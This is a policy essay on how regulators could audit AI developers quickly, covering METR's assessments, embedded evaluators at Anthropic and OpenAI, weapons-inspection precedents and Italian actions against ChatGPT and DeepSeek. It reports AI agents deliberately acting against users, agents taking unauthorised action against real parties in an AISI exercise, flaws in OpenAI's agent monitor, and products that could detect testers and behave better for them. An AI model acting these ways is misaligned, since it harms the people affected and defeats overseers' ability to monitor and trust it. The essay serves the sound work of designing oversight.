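METR has moved from assessing single models towards assessing whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out the plan, and the first result was the Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report's title gives the assessment dates as February and March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May. If the work began at the start of February, it took about 15 weeks to reach publication.

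Preparation took additional time, partly because METR had to negotiate agreements for the project, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). About six months passed between the published plan and the report. An authority with legal powers could skip most of the negotiating.

For the report, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, asked the companies how they used their agents, and documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR thinks assessors could do this periodically, and considers it much more promising than examining one model when it goes on sale. However, METR was assessing risk and did not check whether any of the four companies had broken a rule.

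METR spent 11 weeks investigating a single question at Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had access to staff and confidential data, but it described the flow of information as relatively narrow, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests. METR changed its view several times on what might hold back further progress as it received more detailed information.

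The 11 weeks may also leave out some of the preparation. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the process with METR began "earlier in the year". The public got only part of the result, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

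This was probably close to an AAL-2 audit in length and access. Its subject also kept changing, and by the time METR published its view of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the company had finished training at least two more.

These durations don't show that a narrow compliance check needs months, because both projects were evaluations. METR had to judge how capable or how fast something was, partly from employees' guesses about their own productivity. The three weeks that one METR staff member spent testing part of Anthropic's monitoring may be a better comparison for a rapid audit, although that person was searching for weaknesses rather than checking a single claim.

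### A narrow inquiry first

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that it suggests doing narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

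The early questions are mostly factual, such as which models took part and which safeguards were active. The deeper questions are about causes, such as whether training rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the reason for it. To answer these, investigators would need access to the models and the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

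Stages are also practical because there are too many incidents to investigate them all in depth. At six weeks each, the 44 incidents in the Frontier Risk Report would take one team about five years. Short inquiries would help a regulator pick the few that deserve a longer investigation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes the basic facts of an air crash within about 30 days and its finding on the cause a year or more later. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI. It would open an investigation only when a clear trigger was met and would examine only that incident. This would reassure companies that a complaint won't become a search of everything they do. But a strict limit would stop an investigator from looking into a second team that had also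 switched off its monitor. The rules should at least let the investigator refer that team's case to the regulator.

The second stage of an audit may never happen, because the public loses interest after the first report and the company has little reason to invite anyone back. METR is now investigating incidents at Anthropic as well, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate. A law could specify in advance which findings trigger a deeper investigation.

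First reports are also least reliable on motives, as OpenAI's first account of the break-in showed, so a first-stage report should stick to events.

At Larkfield, the first stage might look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Order the company to keep all records; copy the monitor's settings and their history; confirm that the monitor is on |
| 3–9 | Collect the safety framework, the team's computing records and the cloud company's bills; build an independent list of sessions |
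| 10–16 | Compare the list with the monitor's records; interview the team and whoever approved the exemption |
| 17–23 | Read a sample of the unmonitored sessions; look for incident reports |
| 24–27 | Let Larkfield comment on a draft |
| 28–30 | Correct errors and deliver the findings |

By day 30 the regulator should have answers to nearly all of its original questions. It will know less about what the model did in the 440 unmonitored sessions. If auditors read 60 of them, they have about a 95% chance of finding something serious if it occurred in 5% of all the sessions, but a 14% chance if it occurred in only one. An AI model could search all 440, but it might make the kinds of mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol made at OpenAI.

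A second stage would take months. Investigators would examine whether other teams had similar exemptions, whether the monitor would have caught anything, and, if the model misbehaved, why. Any of three findings would justify this stage: computing records that no log explains, a serious incident in one of the sampled sessions, or an exemption that came from senior management and so might apply elsewhere. If investigators find none of these, the regulator can close the case after a month without judging whether the monitor was effective.

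## How can outsiders get in quickly without exposing secrets?

The 30-day plan for Larkfield assumes the auditor can start on the first day. At OpenAI, outside researchers arrived 18 days after the break-in and had to agree on terms with the company before they could read anything. Developers have good reason to be careful about visitors, since a few sentences about a new training method could save a rival months of work.

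Governments faced a similar problem when they let foreign inspectors into chemical plants and nuclear sites. They agreed on visits at a few hours' notice, with rules about what the host may hide. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead been trying to have outside assessors work inside their companies before anything has gone wrong.

### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects declared factories to routine inspections. A member country that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection, and the convention's verification annex sets most of the time limits in hours.

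| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's council can block an abusive request by a three-quarters vote | 12 hours after receiving it |
| The OPCW notifies the accused country | At least 12 hours before inspectors land |
| The country starts recording all vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they land |
| The country brings the inspectors to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they land |
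| The country lets them in | 108 hours after they land |
| The inspectors leave | 84 hours after entry, unless the country agrees to more |
| The inspectors deliver their final report | 30 days after the inspection |

If the accused country gets the minimum notice and every other step takes as long as the rules allow, inspectors enter the site five days after the warning. The whole process, including the report, takes about 39 days. Much of the delay before entry is for arguing about the site's boundary, since the accused country may propose a different one from the accuser's. During that dispute, inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples just outside the boundary.

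Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that let a site shield its secrets while giving inspectors the evidence they need. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can insist that inspectors test samples only for the chemicals the convention lists, to protect a company's recipes. If it doesn't want to open every building, it can ask them to choose some at random. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to settle the suspicion.

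In more than 29 years, no country has asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did so would be openly accusing another of a grave crime, and might have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim innocence even if it had spent the five days cleaning up. It could also demand an inspection in return. Governments have milder options, such as asking for clarification. In Syria, the OPCW investigated reported chemical attacks through a fact-finding mission, which it set up in 2014 with the government's consent.

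The right is also weaker than it looks on paper, because the US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Defenders say that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating even if nobody requests one, but the lack of requests is equally consistent with the threat not deterring cheating.

By contrast, the United States has opened more than 40 cases under the labour mechanism. The difference probably depends largely on who has to make the accusation. Unions gain from filing a petition, and the US government risks little by acting on one against a factory in Mexico. If an AI law relied on governments accusing other governments, or laboratories accusing other laboratories, its powers could easily go unused.

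### Nuclear visits at two hours' notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, partly because they had little right to look elsewhere. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into more places. About 140 countries have brought one into force.

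The protocol calls these extra visits complementary access. The agency must normally give 24 hours' notice in writing and state its reasons. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can enter any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The agency usually lets the country explain an inconsistency first, but can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

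Managed access applies here too. A country can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, keep people safe or stop weapons know-how from spreading. But these arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The IAEA uses complementary access routinely. It chooses the sites itself, so no government has to make an accusation, and most visits are ordinary checks that imply no wrongdoing. An AI regulator could likewise make some short-notice visits every year without waiting for a complaint. A visit prompted by a tip would then attract less attention, which would help protect whoever sent the tip.

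Short notice works only if the host complies. In January 2020 the agency asked Iran for access to two places where it suspected old, undeclared nuclear work, and Iran refused. The agency's board called on Iran to cooperate in June, but inspectors got in only in late August and September, seven months or more after the request, despite the 24-hour rule. Their samples from both places still contained particles of processed uranium.

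Uranium particles can survive for years in dust and soil, even after a clean-up, but an AI developer could delete every log of an eleven-day violation well within seven months. The developer's duty to preserve records therefore matters more than how many hours' notice it gets, and that duty should apply before auditors travel to the site.

### Proposals to inspect AI developers

Recent proposals for inspecting AI mostly concern agreements between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, without exposing what the chips are computing. Three rely on hardware, such as security features inside the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.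 The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the race to build AI smarter than people. The treaty would cap the computing power used in training runs and move any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips into declared, monitored buildings. It borrows challenge inspections for places where a country is suspected of hiding chips. Sixteen chips fit in a couple of server cabinets, so they could be hidden in a vast number of places.

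*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a less intrusive approach, in which an international agency would check national regulators and national authorities would still inspect companies. Countries without an approved regulatory system couldn't import advanced chips. National inspection suits a rapid audit better, because a regulator that shares a legal system with the developer can get a court order and doesn't have to negotiate with a foreign state.

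All three proposals deal mainly with chips and training runs. The key question in the Larkfield case is who switched off a monitor, which no device attached to a chip would reveal. Still, several steps in the chemical and nuclear rules could work at a developer with little change.

| Rule for weapons inspectors | Possible version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Record every vehicle that leaves the site | Block deletions and record large transfers of data from the first notice |
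| Let inspectors choose buildings at random | Let auditors choose teams, dates and sessions at random |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Run an agreed script on the company's machines that reports only whether each session had a monitor |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Black out model designs, training methods and customers' names |
| Offer another way to settle the question when withholding access | The same, with a deadline of a day or two |
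| Let a council block abusive requests within 12 hours | Let a judge do so in the same time |

The script would protect secrets best. Its output for 440 sessions could be a list of 440 yes-or-no answers, from which a rival would learn nothing. The auditor would have to check that the script worked as described and ran on the complete records, but could do so without taking anything out of the building.

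AI audits shouldn't repeat the long argument over a site's boundary. If the two sides debated for three days which folders the audit covers, a dishonest manager could use that time to change them. The regulator should set the scope in its first order and let the company contest it once the evidence is secure.

Managed access has a weakness at an AI developer that it doesn't have at a factory, because some of the developer's secrets are simple enough to remember. A visitor can't memorise billions of weights, but can easily remember that a new model has an unusual design, and covering equipment doesn't help once an engineer has explained the design aloud. A narrow audit can usually avoid this problem, since none of the six questions about Larkfield requires the auditor to know how the model works. The problem is often unavoidable in an open-ended assessment of whether a model is dangerous.

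### The pledges of September 2026

The IAEA can give two hours' notice instead of 24 because its inspectors are already on the site. An embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, would have a similar head start.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would host such assessors. They would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman called the idea good and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

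Both companies already let outsiders in, but on tighter terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices "never left the premises". They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, published only a broad summary, and couldn't tell readers what OpenAI had removed from it.

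This pilot shows that two closely supervised outsiders can find serious faults in three weeks. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, so the public has to take the company's word that those vulnerabilities are gone.

### Anthropic: Faculty, METR and SecureBio

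On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, but conceded that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

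The choice soon drew criticism. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. On the day the choice of Accenture was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent assessors shouldn't be owned by a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic.

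METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on similar risks, so Anthropic doesn't choose whom the team interviews.

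Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. In return, the six METR assessors have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic's French article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the assessors' material. Anthropic withholds architecture details because the assessors may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

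No other assessor has rights like METR's yet. Anthropic has divided assessors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, and METR is the only one in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Faculty's work was still at an early stage in October, and its access and publication rights were more limited than METR's.

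Under this tiered system, an assessor earns better access by satisfying the company it assesses. Anthropic, for example, has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. A company could still defend the tiers as a way of building trust before sharing more.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November. METR is again one of them, along with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord.

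The table sets METR's terms at Anthropic beside those at OpenAI.

| Assessor | Team and duration | Subject and access | Who picks the staff interviewed | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; ongoing | Risks, incidents and practices; most internal systems | METR and the employees themselves | No veto; cuts in fixed categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
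| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves them in advance; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports; OpenAI can cut confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; samples of models and records from that run | Not stated | Findings published after OpenAI removes confidential information |
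| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size not stated; six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; selected models, tests and results | OpenAI approves them in advance | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning is a training stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this covers less than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

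Apollo's contract has the most detailed rules, and some of them would be serious obstacles in a compliance audit. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, risky for security or harmful to its intellectual property. Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

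This confirmation rule is defensible, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's work and a casual remark shouldn't become a published finding. But it lets OpenAI control the evidence least likely to appear in records. For example, a manager's spoken permission to switch off a monitor might leave no trace that Apollo could find independently.

The rule about approved staff is worse for a rapid audit. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under such a rule, if the Larkfield engineer told an assessor that her neighbours had switched off their monitor, the assessor would have to alert the company before hearing the details, so she would do better to call the regulator.

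Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Slack messages would often show who knew what and when, which is the hardest thing to establish about a late incident report. They would also contain a lot of private and commercially sensitive conversation, so a company has some reason to refuse unlimited access. Limiting the search to a few names and dates would address most of that objection.

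OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

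The critics are right that these terms don't amount to employee-like access, since an OpenAI employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. For a compliance audit, however, the choice of research topics is a bigger problem than the level of access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four study how models behave or how well OpenAI's tests and tools work. Even excellent research on those topics might not show a regulator whether the company had broken a rule.

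### Who decides what the public reads?

Amodei had said that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators, and a week later it announced the terms with METR.

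The companies feared that assessors would reveal trade secrets in their reports or take them to a rival. This worry is reasonable because the same few organisations assess several developers, and their staff could later join one. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. The second idea would protect secrets, but with so few qualified people it could leave some companies without an assessor.

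Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators, it said, while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts.

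Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, objects that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Assessors who expect to lose that access after a harsh report may soften it without the company censoring them. There is some evidence of milder pressure. METR and Redwood had been wary of discouraging future invitations, and they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it.

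The hardest disagreements involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. The new model designs that worried OpenAI's fired safety researchers are an example. Anyone assessing the risk of such a design needs to know how it works, and rivals would want the same information. Limiting redactions to narrow categories doesn't solve this, because architecture is one of those categories.

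The regulator can read everything, including what the company calls secret, and publish a compliance finding that gives only the rule, the dates and whether the company broke the rule. A finding such as "Larkfield ran an unreleased model for eleven days without the monitoring it had promised" contains nothing a competitor could use. The public would have to trust the regulator, but that is easier than trusting the company.

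Assessors who publish wider research need more protection. In their letter, which more than 200 people had signed by mid-October, the researchers ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. These, plus a right to describe any redactions, seem a sensible minimum. Apollo can already explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do after their pilot at OpenAI in the summer.

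### Does standing access make a later audit faster?

An embedded assessor should make an audit faster if they know the relevant part of the company. METR's six people at Anthropic presumably know by now where the company keeps its logs and whom to ask about them. In the plan for Larkfield, the auditor spends days 3 to 9 collecting documents and building an independent list of sessions. An embedded assessor who already kept such a list could save most of that week, and could confirm on the first day that nobody had started deleting records.

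The saving depends on how much the assessors can cover, and six people can't cover much of a company with thousands of staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with the material. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but the point is hard to dispute. An assessor confined to one training run, as METR is at OpenAI, would be little help in investigating a monitor that another team switched off.

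Short contracts also limit the benefit. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement in November, they will end in mid-March. The Larkfield engineer contacted the regulator at that point in the year, and a team that had just returned its laptops could only describe from memory how things used to work.

Confidentiality terms could prevent an assessor from helping a regulator at all. METR's team at Anthropic can't discuss its work with other METR staff, so it might need Anthropic's permission to brief a regulator. A law on rapid audits should void any contract term that stops an assessor from answering the regulator's questions. It should also protect a developer's employees who speak to embedded assessors.

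### Does it compromise independence?

Money is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

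The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI company. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against letting a developer choose and pay the auditor who decides whether it broke the law. By that standard, Accenture's role at Anthropic is the most doubtful of the arrangements. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence, but also that OpenAI considered it a valuable supplier.

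An assessor can also lose independence without being paid. METR found faults in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, and OpenAI used the findings to improve it. If METR later investigated an allegation that the improved monitoring had failed, it would be judging a system it had helped to repair. Accountants call this self-review, and the usual solution is to have a different assessor do the job.

Bank supervision, which both Amodei and Anthropic offer as a model, is a mixed precedent. The examiners inside large American banks work for public authorities with legal powers, so a bank can't end their stay by letting a contract lapse. But the US bank regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of some reports and that the examiners hadn't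 followed up on the omission. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and its six assessors have far fewer people and no legal powers.

Some of this may change. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of AI legislation, alongside a separate requirement for testing and auditing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz still thought that neither company was giving fully employee-like access, because even well-meaning developers have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying.

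A rapid audit would also work best with the two jobs kept separate, as they are in Amodei's list. The embedded assessor could raise the alarm, show the auditor where the records are and give evidence like any other witness. The auditor would come from outside, answer to the regulator and decide whether the company broke the rule. If Larkfield had switched off its monitor while an assessor was working in the same building, the auditor would also need to ask why the assessor hadn't noticed.

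## Can a deployed system be checked faster than its developer?

A deployed system can usually be checked faster than its developer. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, so a regulator can start testing on the day a complaint arrives, without visiting the company or asking its permission. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, two days after sending its first letter.

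Checking a deployed system is faster because it covers only what customers can see. Larkfield, the fictional developer, ran an unreleased model without the monitor it had promised, and asking its public chatbot questions would not have revealed this.

### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders were testing products this way long before AI. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of diesel cars on ordinary roads, showing that two Volkswagens emitted many times more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's consent. But the company didn't admit until September 2015 that its software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. The road tests had proved that the cars exceeded the limit, but not that Volkswagen's code was the cause.

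An AI product is easier to obtain than a car, and a tester can send it thousands of prompts in a day. If a rule forbids a certain output outright, one example proves a violation. The tester should record the prompt, the answer, the time and the account used, because the company may change the system overnight, making the test impossible to repeat.

Testers see only the version that their own account gets. If a company recognised the regulator's account, it could make the system behave more carefully for that account, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. The regulator should therefore sign up like any other customer. The law also limits what testers can try. In many countries, a tester who got a chatbot to produce sexual images of children could be committing a crime.

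With the developers' cooperation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could investigate more deeply. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026, and in ten of those runs AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The runs took place from 25 to 28 July, and the report was out by 4 August (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). Explaining the behaviour took longer. AISI rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, ran further experiments in it, and published its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October, 12 weeks after the tests.

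AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which ordinary customers can't switch off. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the versions on sale. An auditor who tested those versions instead would learn little about what the models can do without filters.

The exercise also shows how little evidence a quick check can provide. Two of the models accounted for 78 of the 122 runs, which left about nine runs for each of the other five. A model that misbehaved in 20% of runs would have a 13% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

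### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen other people's names and email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy until further notice. The authority's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the board ratified it on 8 April.

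The Garante had opened the case after reading press reports and hadn't inspected anything, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Apart from the leak, it objected that OpenAI didn't tell people it had collected their data, had no apparent legal basis for training models on it, and didn't check users' ages. It also said ChatGPT got facts about people wrong, which it had confirmed with its own tests, according to the announcement reproduced by Otto Schmidt (2023).

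Anyone could have checked the privacy notice and the sign-up page in an afternoon. OpenAI's legal basis was harder to check. An outsider could see that the company hadn't stated a convincing one, but couldn't see what data it had used or how it had weighed people's interests. The Garante did not ask OpenAI how ChatGPT worked until 4 April, five days after restricting it.

The order gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. In response, OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April for the restriction to be suspended. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again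 on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

By then OpenAI had published a notice about its use of personal data in training, added forms for objecting to that use or asking for deletion, and put an age check on the service. The Garante could confirm each measure by visiting the website, but some were weak. The age check relied on the date of birth that users typed in, so a ten-year-old could pass it by entering a false one. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people. It now cited its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training on users' data, as the order allowed, but no one had yet established that this interest outweighed the users' own.

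The last two measures caused more trouble. OpenAI was supposed to agree with the Garante on an information campaign in the main Italian media. Instead, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and placed notices in two papers without consulting the Garante. The Garante objected within days and was still dissatisfied in June. OpenAI also had to start proper age verification by 30 September, and told the Garante on 29 September which company it had chosen to do it.

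### The fine that didn't last

The full investigation continued after the service came back. On 2 November 2024, more than 19 months after the leak, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failings that included not reporting the leak to the authority, training models without a legal basis and not running the agreed campaign. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026.

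The court annulled the order on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as that base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court rejected this argument and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. Other national authorities had already sent their files there.

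The temporary order therefore changed ChatGPT within a month, while the investigation had produced no penalty that still stood three years after the leak. This supports fast provisional measures less strongly than it appears to. OpenAI negotiated with the Garante over the temporary order, so the case doesn't show whether a judge would have accepted evidence gathered in ten days. The annulment also concerned which authority was in charge, so it doesn't show that the longer investigation reached the wrong conclusions. The GDPR allows a national authority to take urgent provisional measures even when another country leads the case, so a rapid restriction may be legally possible where a fine is not.

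### DeepSeek in two days

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purpose, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied the next day that they hadn't entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that European law didn't apply to them.

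On 30 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that the DeepSeek app was gone from the app stores, but the website still worked and people who had registered earlier could log in. The Garante banned the companies behind DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The evidence in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) consists of what staff found in the app stores and on the website, a privacy policy, and a letter from the companies. The policy was available only in English and stated that DeepSeek kept data in China. The companies had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU.

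The letter worsened DeepSeek's position, because the Garante treated the failure to answer its main questions as a violation of the duty to cooperate. A regulator with this power can act without waiting for a stalling company to answer.

The order also shows signs of haste. It cites a privacy policy updated on 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued, where it presumably means 2024. It dates the companies' reply to 29 January, but the Garante's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives 30 January. It describes the ban as definitive, although the investigation had only just opened. None of this undermines the finding that Italians could still use the website. A more serious weakness is the claim that storing data in China violated the rules on security, because a privacy policy can show where data goes but not how well it is protected there.

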